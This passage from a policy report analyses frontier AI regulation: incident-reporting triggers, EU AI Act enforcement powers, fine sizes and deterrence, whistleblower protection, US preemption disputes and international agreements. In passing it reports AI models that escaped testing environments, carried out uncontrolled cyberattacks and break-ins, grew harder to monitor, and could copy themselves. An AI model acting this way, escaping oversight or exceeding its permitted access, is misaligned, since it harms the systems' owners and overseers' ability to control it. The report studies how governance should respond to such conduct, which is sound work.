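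In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

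The Commission's question about how many incidents there had been suggests that it did not have complete reports. The companies may have filed nothing, or they may have reported only the cases they considered serious. The request also shows that the Commission can seek information without first proving that an incident met the legal definition. This makes a narrow reporting trigger less damaging, but only when officials already know that something has happened. In this case, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents publicly.

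Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other groups and several researchers urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Near misses, small harms and permanent damage

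In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well reporting triggers work. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention and applied them to ten incidents, ranging from a state-sponsored hacking campaign to an alleged ricin plot. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. They then used the results to look for blind spots in the EU AI Act and SB 53.

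First, both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model helping someone with a biological weapon but cannot know whether that person ever built it. A hospital or police force might see the result, but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and conclude that some events should be reported immediately, even if no one has been harmed. These events are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control. Public health has worked this way for years. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

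Schwab and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses. The Code comes closest, since a report on a serious incident must include any patterns the company has noticed that seem connected to it, such as data on near misses. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss by itself reaches the AI Office only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss materially undermines the case for the model's safety, and then usually through an update to the company's safety documents. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector are more demanding, since a concern that a serious incident may occur is enough to trigger a report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats coverage of near misses as one sign that a country is ready for AI incidents.

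Reporting rules can also miss harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who hadn't consented. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding cases together. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require firms to combine technical failures that share a cause.

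Some harms don't have a starting point. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the share rose to 0.10 percent, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected, with no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such rates and requiring a report when one rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would need shared definitions and continuous data from developers, neither of which exists yet.

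The laws also give little weight to whether damage is permanent. Once someone has published stolen model weights, nobody can recall them, so a regulator would want to hear about the theft even if it had done no harm yet. The AI Act mentions irreversibility, but in a way that narrows the duty to report, because it requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. Read literally, a three-day blackout might not qualify under that heading if the power came back and nobody was hurt.

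Ten incidents are a small sample, and other people might have classified some of them differently. The criticism of the EU applies better to the AI Act than to the Code, which has a five-day deadline for reporting the theft of model weights. A wider trigger can still miss incidents. The ricin plot failed the researchers' own test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

### Few duties outside the EU and the American states

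Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions and found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident reporting. Nineteen of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are from the EU, and the third is a Brazilian rule about generative AI in the courts.

Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. The study leaves out the United States and China, so California's reporting duty isn't counted. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions in the study's four areas but none on incident reporting. South Korea has binding safety duties for the largest models, but its only reporting channel is the voluntary one for financial companies.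 The draft notification in the table, out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may close part of that gap.

### A new channel or an old one?

A government can build a reporting channel for AI, as the EU has, or add AI to an existing one, as India, Israel and South Korea mostly do. Eight of the 27 provisions use existing channels, which governments originally set up for financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, or online safety.

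Using an existing reporting channel for AI incidents is quick because the regulator already has staff and legal powers, and companies know whom to call. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations should report within six hours. But existing channels keep their original criteria for what must be reported. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however dangerous it is. Israel's money-laundering authority has avoided part of this problem by telling banks to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

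The break-ins involving Anthropic's models show that reporting rules written for other purposes would miss facts about the model. If the database contained personal data about people in the EU, the organisation that owned it might have had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach. The authority would have learned that someone had broken in, but not necessarily which model did it, why, or whether the same model had done it elsewhere. Only the developer could have explained that, and data protection law applies mainly to whoever held the data.

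A dedicated reporting channel is therefore worth having for developers of frontier models, while an existing one may be enough for a bank or hospital that uses AI. The EU is heading towards roughly this division. Under Article 73, providers of certain high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance on how these duties fit together.

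Even a good dedicated channel shows each regulator only one company at a time. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample with the job of combining reports from several developers. If the same failure appeared in three companies' models, each might report a minor problem, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern. The same gap exists across borders, though the United States announced an incident channel with China in September 2026.

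### Should a report protect the company that files it?

Under Annex 13, the international rules on aviation accident investigation, inquiries aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The idea is that people will speak more freely if their words won't be used to punish them. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident.

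India's planned national database of AI incidents would similarly separate reporting from penalties, and an Indian committee on AI in finance has recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach". China's cybersecurity measures allow leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

The case for protection is strongest for near misses, because the threat of punishment does little to get them reported. Suppose the law requires a company to report a near miss that nobody outside has noticed, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the expected fine is $50,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue would barely notice. Reporting could cost it far more in lost customers. A higher fine would help somewhat, but a regulator can't fine companies for failing to report events it never discovers.

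The events of July 2026 also show how much one company's disclosure can help others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found its own break-ins a day later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open connection.

The case against protection is that AI incidents are not much like pilots' mistakes. A pilot who reports an error is one person who could lose a licence, while an AI developer is a company that may have taken a risk to save money or get ahead of a rival. If reporting gave the company immunity, it could act recklessly and then avoid penalties by filing a report. People who were harmed would also have good reason to object if their evidence were kept confidential.

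These aims conflict less if the law treats near misses and serious incidents differently. A company that promptly reports a near miss could be protected from fines based on that report, unless it had been reckless or had hidden evidence. If an incident has hurt people, the company would have to report it and would remain liable. Even aviation's no-blame rule covers only the safety investigation, and courts can decide separately who should pay.

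Employees also need protection, since they are often the only people who know that a company has not reported an incident. California's SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Gluck, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

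## What is forbidden outright, and how are the rules enforced?

Most prohibitions on AI target how people use it rather than what a model can do. Sanctions vary widely. The European Commission can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and have a model recalled, while New York's maximum penalty is $3 million and Japan's AI law has no penalties. As far as the public record shows, the Commission has used its new powers only to ask questions.

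### Uses, capabilities and outcomes

A ban can target a use, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, or a capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. It can also target an outcome, such as a system injuring someone, whatever the cause. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including those in soft law and unpassed bills. Ninety target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

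Legislators prefer to ban uses of AI rather than abilities, partly because criminal law already forbids actions and can easily include offences involving AI. Another reason is that many dangerous abilities also have good uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief break in, and a ban on break-ins leaves the repairs legal.

The police can enforce a ban on using a model to make a nerve agent only once somebody has started, because no test can show whether a particular customer will try. A regulator can, however, test whether the model gives working instructions before anyone outside the company has access to it. Acting late is tolerable for fraud, where courts can often compensate the victims, but it is a poor way to deal with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

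Capability bans would therefore be most valuable for the worst harms, but Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking ability. About a fifth of the capability bans are binding, compared with about half of the use bans. Nineteen of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India.

None of the 127 prohibitions defines the level of capability that triggers it. Suppose a law forbids models that can copy themselves, and a model does so in two of 100 attempts on a poorly secured test network. The developer could argue that two successes under easy conditions don't count, and the law would give a court no way to decide. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign for an international agreement, focuses on capabilities and would face the same problem.

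### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. They include social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, scraping the internet for facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work.

Some of these bans are close to absolute. No company may build a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping, whatever its reasons. Other bans are conditional. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need a judge or independent authority to approve it first. An employer may use AI to infer staff members' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. Schwab and colleagues class 90 percent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional.

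The Digital Omnibus added another ban to the Act. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

Authorities can sometimes enforce a use-based rule like this ban before anyone is harmed. Article 5 forbids companies to sell systems for the banned practices, as well as forbidding people to use them. If an app's maker advertises that it undresses people, an authority can act on the advertisement. General-purpose image models are harder to regulate this way, because nobody sells them for this purpose and the same capability has many legitimate uses. Grok, for example, was a general chatbot, and at its peak it produced thousands of sexualised images an hour. To stop a product like that in advance, someone has to test what it will produce when users ask, which is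 much the same as testing a capability.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance company Sorena. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. National authorities do much of the enforcement, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says the powers the Commission has had since August 2 also cover prohibited practices.

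### Who would notice a breach?

Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions don't mention any way of detecting a breach. Of those that do, most require the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14 percent (about eight prohibitions) name an outside monitor, such as an accredited certification body in a Dubai free zone or the police in Taiwan.

Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 (69 percent) specify no means of detection, compared with about half of the other bans (calculated by subtraction). Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans are mostly in regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

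Some bans can be enforced even if they don't name a detection mechanism. Laws against murder don't name one either, and detectives still solve murders. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has a strong reason to complain, and she can show the police the image. The study records what the texts specify, so it can't show how well anyone enforces them.

When a model has a forbidden ability that no one has used yet, there is no victim to report it. The developer may be the only party that knows about the ability, and it may not have checked for it. A capability ban therefore needs a testing duty or an inspector much more than a ban on fake nudes does, but only about two fifths of capability bans name any means of detection. No American state currently has a capability ban, since New York removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before it took effect.

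### From a letter to a recall

The EU has the fullest set of enforcement powers over frontier developers. They run from a request for documents to removal from the market:

1. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers.
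2. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. The Commission can then request measures under Article 93. It can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
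4. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing access, giving misleading answers and ignoring a requested measure are all grounds for a fine.

Even a recall is formally a request, but the threat of a fine makes it hard to refuse. Oddly, the Commission can request a recall whenever one is necessary and appropriate, but it can request risk reduction, a milder step, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

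*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging, so that it can't see which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them. Contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months count against an outside expert's independence. A government institute that tests by agreement, such as Britain's AISI, can't insist on any of this.

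The regulation also lets the Commission issue emergency orders to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention such orders, so a developer might ask a court whether procedural rules can create them.

Imposing a fine takes longer. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must act within five years of the conduct, but each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

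### What the Commission has done since August

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers only when those dialogues aren't enough.

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on August 24, three weeks after receiving them. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was more complex than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

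*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's tone hardened in September, when a spokesperson, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. If their answers to the formal requests are also insufficient, Article 92 would let the AI Office evaluate the models itself.

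The November questions described earlier came next. There is no public sign that, by early December, the Commission had forced an evaluation of a model, restricted one or fined anyone. An open letter reported by Uuk urges EU leaders to go beyond information requests, which suggests that its signatories knew of no such step either.

Four months is a short time for enforcement work. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. But a frontier model may be obsolete in two years, so a fine that took that long would punish the company without affecting the model that caused the problem. This makes the emergency orders and recall powers more important.

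The reach of the Commission's powers is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts among legal experts. The developers' best argument is probably that many duties apply to models on the market, while some of these models were still in the laboratory. That argument is weaker for a model that was already on the market when it misbehaved in a test. It also does little to protect a company that gives the Commission misleading answers, which are a separate ground for a fine.

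A lack of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or roughly one for each company that received a letter in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people in the whole office work on AI safety. The office can buy some outside expertise, and METR already has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

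### Penalties in the American states and Asia

The three American state laws allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but negotiated amendments lowered them. The amended law also lets developers argue that another person or factor caused the harm, a defence that California's law doesn't spell out.

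Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act, so enforcement depends on state officials. When the registration portal opened in November, a spokesperson declined to say what the state would do to companies that failed to register, according to Chip Dispatch. The state is helping to fund a new research centre at Binghamton, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will evaluate advanced systems and help officials review companies' safety frameworks.

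South Korea's AI Basic Act limits fines to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the science ministry must first order it to correct the fault, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Because of the grace period, fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

China relies more on controlling the service. Article 21 of its 2023 measures on generative AI applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For a company whose customers are mostly in China, a suspension could be far more expensive than any American state's fine.

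Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. It can't fine companies that ignore them. This may work tolerably with Japanese companies, which reportedly treat ministry guidance as an instruction, but it seems less likely to work with a foreign developer that has few staff in the country.

The table applies these fines to a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which is just large enough to face the heavier American duties. It assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

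| Rule | Largest fine for this company | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practices | €35 million (about $40 million) | 8% |
| EU, general-purpose models | €15 million (about $17 million) | 3.5% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.6% |
| California, and first violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million each | 0.2% |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.004% |
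| China | Depends on which other law applies | Varies |
| Japan | None | 0% |

The company earns $1 million in about 17 hours and the amount of the Korean fine in about 20 minutes. In the EU, the fixed sums apply because they are higher than the percentages for a company this size. The gap between EU and New York fines widens as companies grow. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion, while New York's $3 million fine would be 0.006 percent of revenue.

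### Do fines of this size deter?

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if the expected fine is smaller than what it gains. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of having to pay it, the fine deters only when

p × F > G.

Suppose the $500 million company has promised in its safety framework to run a test that would delay a new model by a month. The model would add a tenth to its monthly revenue of about $42 million, so the company would gain $4.2 million by skipping the test. Under the EU's limit of about $17 million, the fine would deter the company if it thought its chance of paying was above 24 percent. Under New York's original limit of $10 million for a first violation, that chance would have had to be above 42 percent. A fine of $1 million or $3 million wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to pay.

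These fines are maximums, and a court may well impose less. But the attorney general could count several violations in one episode, such as a skipped test, a false statement about it and a late incident report. The state laws are too new to know how courts will count violations. Even so, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the law treats a risk as catastrophic above $1 billion in damage.

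The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in Congress in September 2026, would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Daily penalties suit a continuing failure, such as not publishing a framework, because the total grows with each day of delay, but they are much less effective against a single reckless release.

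Taking a model off the market is a stronger threat than most of these fines. If half of the company's revenue came from one model, each month without it would cost about $21 million, more than the EU's largest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The loss grows with the business, and withdrawal also stops the danger, at least when the company runs the model on its own servers. But officials may be reluctant to use such a severe sanction, particularly if hospitals and other businesses depend on the model. Fines are still useful for the many breaches, such as late paperwork, that nobody would shut a service down for.

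### Publicity and whistleblowers

Bad publicity can hurt a company more than a small fine, especially if the company sells to banks and governments. The American state laws, which require companies to publish information, depend largely on this effect. It is unreliable, though. Anthropic drew loud criticism when it dropped its commitment to pause, but it didn't restore the commitment.

For publicity to work, the companies also have to be named. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't identify the companies that received the August letters, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That was probably fair, since nobody had accused them of anything, but it meant the letters did little to embarrass them. The October requests put much more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, because the public knew who had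 received them and why.

Whistleblowers mainly raise p, the chance that a breach comes to light. Employees can see a skipped test or an altered report that no outsider would find. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) describes the tool's channels for employees and users as confidential. Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's general protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. Where the fine is large enough, the risk of being reported could change a company's decision. In the example above, a company that put its chance of paying an EU fine at 10 percent would skip the test, but it would run the test if it feared a report from one of its own testers and raised that estimate to 30 percent. The same change would have no effect on a company facing a $1 million fine.

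California's AI-specific protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such protection, but the state's labour law bars retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public safety. That law is much harder to use when a company has done something alarming but legal, such as raising its own threshold for a dangerous capability shortly before a launch.

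## How far have national rules converged, and what do international agreements add?

Governments are converging on what they ask of frontier developers, which is to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. But they disagree about which developers must comply, and most have no law requiring them to. International agreements add very little. None of the main ones legally obliges a developer to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release.

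### What the surveys found

CSIS found those four duties in all nine of the texts it compared. Eight of the nine also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights. The texts differ much more in which risks and companies they cover. Every American bill in the sample covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control. The newer bills add loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while the state laws that passed apply to developers and, in Illinois, their auditors.

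Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions use similar forms of governance but give them different legal force. They found 382 provisions in the four areas they studied, of which 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. Just over half of those 85 are in the EU (26) and Brazil (18), and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. Those 12 come from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on a model's developer.

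Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on risk assessment, one of CSIS's four shared duties, but only the EU and South Korea have binding duties in force that apply to developers across the whole economy. Forty-six percent of the risk assessment provisions require public authorities to do the assessment themselves. Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority, so most assessments can stay inside the organisation that wrote them.

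The World Internet Conference asked whether 24 countries have working arrangements, which are harder to fake than a strategy document. About two thirds have relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. About a quarter have them for incident reporting, and about a fifth, or roughly five countries, for controlling deployment. More than half take part in international mechanisms, but fewer than 30 percent have stable arrangements for warning each other of risks or holding joint exercises.

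These findings conflict less than they appear to because the surveys cover different stages of regulation, and fewer countries have reached each later stage. A government can put risk assessment in a strategy within months, but a binding duty needs a legislature, and checking compliance needs staff who understand the models.

The choice of categories also affects the results. Schwab and colleagues drew theirs partly from the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains the EU's high coverage. Neither their comparison nor the one by CSIS includes Chinese rules. China's filing standard tests a service mainly for prohibited content, and a developer can meet it without publishing a safety framework. The convergence CSIS describes is therefore mostly between the EU and some American states, and South Korea shares part of it.

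The 22 percent figure, however, probably understates how much binding law matters. Most leading American developers are based in California, so one statute there does more to govern frontier models than dozens of provisions in countries without a leading developer.

### Why do the rules look alike?

One possible explanation for the similarity is the "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread abroad. Companies may follow them everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several, and other governments may copy them. CSIS doubts this explanation. The first influential document on frontier AI was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the EU's negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark when writing their own rules.

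American state laws support CSIS's view. They use Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which South Korea also chose, and cover a much narrower list of risks than the EU does. If the states had copied the EU, they would probably have used its threshold of 10^25 and covered its societal risks. The EU's influence is easier to see in Switzerland, which has no general AI law. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed the lack of one to the country's reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. European influence may still grow in the United States, since California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to the EU's figure.

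CSIS prefers a second explanation, that the rules developed together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then led part of the work on the EU Code soon after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same companies and civil society groups lobbied in both the United States and Europe, in some cases with money from the same philanthropists.

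The overlap extends to work based in China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-leads the programme behind the World Internet Conference's report and also chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, according to Uuk. But shared experts can explain only how ideas travelled, not why legislators kept some and dropped others. Several of these experts also wanted independent evaluation, for example, but California and New York removed it.

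The third explanation, that laws copy what companies already do, accounts for those choices better. More than a year before California required safety frameworks, several leading companies had published them and others had promised to in Seoul. Legislators mostly dropped measures that went further than company practice, such as a shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect". After California passed SB 53 with little controversy, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards its text.

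Governments also influence companies. Bengio and colleagues recorded rapid growth in company frameworks in 2025, when the EU finished its Code and California passed its law. Some companies may have written a framework because they expected a government to require one. Legislators can also go beyond common practice, as Illinois did by keeping the annual audit.

Industry practice therefore seems to explain most of what the laws contain, while the shared experts explain how the same wording spread to so many places. If so, agreement among the laws mostly shows what companies will accept and is weak evidence that the duties are sufficient. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The non-profit SaferAI also rated companies' risk management, and the best scored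 34 percent. Companies with such low scores could still satisfy much of what the laws have in common, though both ratings come from organisations that campaign for stronger safety measures.

### One model, different paperwork

Even if no other government copies the EU's rules, they could still protect people elsewhere by changing the models that everyone uses. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement over whether this will happen.

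The argument against expecting companies to apply the EU's AI rules worldwide rests on a contrast with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others the minimum that their own law requires. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with the model itself.

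The safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, so a signatory that wanted to avoid them outside the EU would have to build a separate version for each market. That would cost far more than complying everywhere.

Each side is right about different duties. A European duty to test or secure a model also helps American users. Suppose a company spends $500 million on training a model and $2 million on its European reports. It will not train a second model to escape a European testing rule, and if the same weights serve every market, it can't protect them from thieves in only one. But it can easily send a detailed report to European regulators and a short one to California's. It could also run stricter filters in some countries than in others, because filters are usually separate from the model.

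The Code can set a worldwide baseline only for companies that sign it, and Meta has not signed. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", which could have extended the code's rules to companies that hadn't signed.

### Washington's attempts to override state laws

A company that sells in the United States may face different rules in each state. Congress could replace them with a federal statute, because federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. It has not done so for frontier AI, so the Trump administration has tried to reduce state regulation by other means.

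President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a draft policy statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

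Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the main opponent of these moves, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the FTC. EPIC seems to be right, at least about the executive order. A president can tell government lawyers to sue and can attach conditions to some funds, but only Congress or a court can stop a state from enforcing its law. The FTC's argument is harder to judge because it depends on how a court would read existing federal statutes. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

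Lawsuits can have an effect before a court decides them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already amended the original law once, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for replacing it.

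Congress has moved closer to the states' position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But CSIS found that the draft's section on frontier models included the same main duties as the state laws. The draft also borrowed a system of independent verification organisations from Virginia and Connecticut.

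The two representatives' later FRONTIER Act specifies more precisely what states could no longer do. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

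On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption". The federal rules would be a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. For example, if Congress required incident reports within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be too long.

Deciding which law is stricter will often be hard. One state might demand reports within a day but define an incident so narrowly that companies rarely have to file one, while another might allow two weeks but include near misses. Someone would have to decide which rule protects the public better, and companies would have a reason to challenge that decision in court. A federal floor also gives up much of the uniformity companies want, because any state could still add requirements.

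In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to outlast the midterms, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

### What the international agreements require

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used; no specific duty for general-purpose models |
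| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Nothing by law; participants answer questions about their own practices |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing bodies | Nothing by law; members test models together and compare methods |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Assess the evidence; the panel can't make rules |
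| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | Nothing; it is a forum for discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Set up an organisation for cooperation; no published duties on developers |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | No published duties |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Article 16 requires countries to have measures for managing the risks of AI systems in general, but the treaty doesn't mention the risks of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction or of losing control of AI. It also lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. Eight of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues'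 study negotiated or signed the treaty, but this added no duty specific to general-purpose models in any of them.

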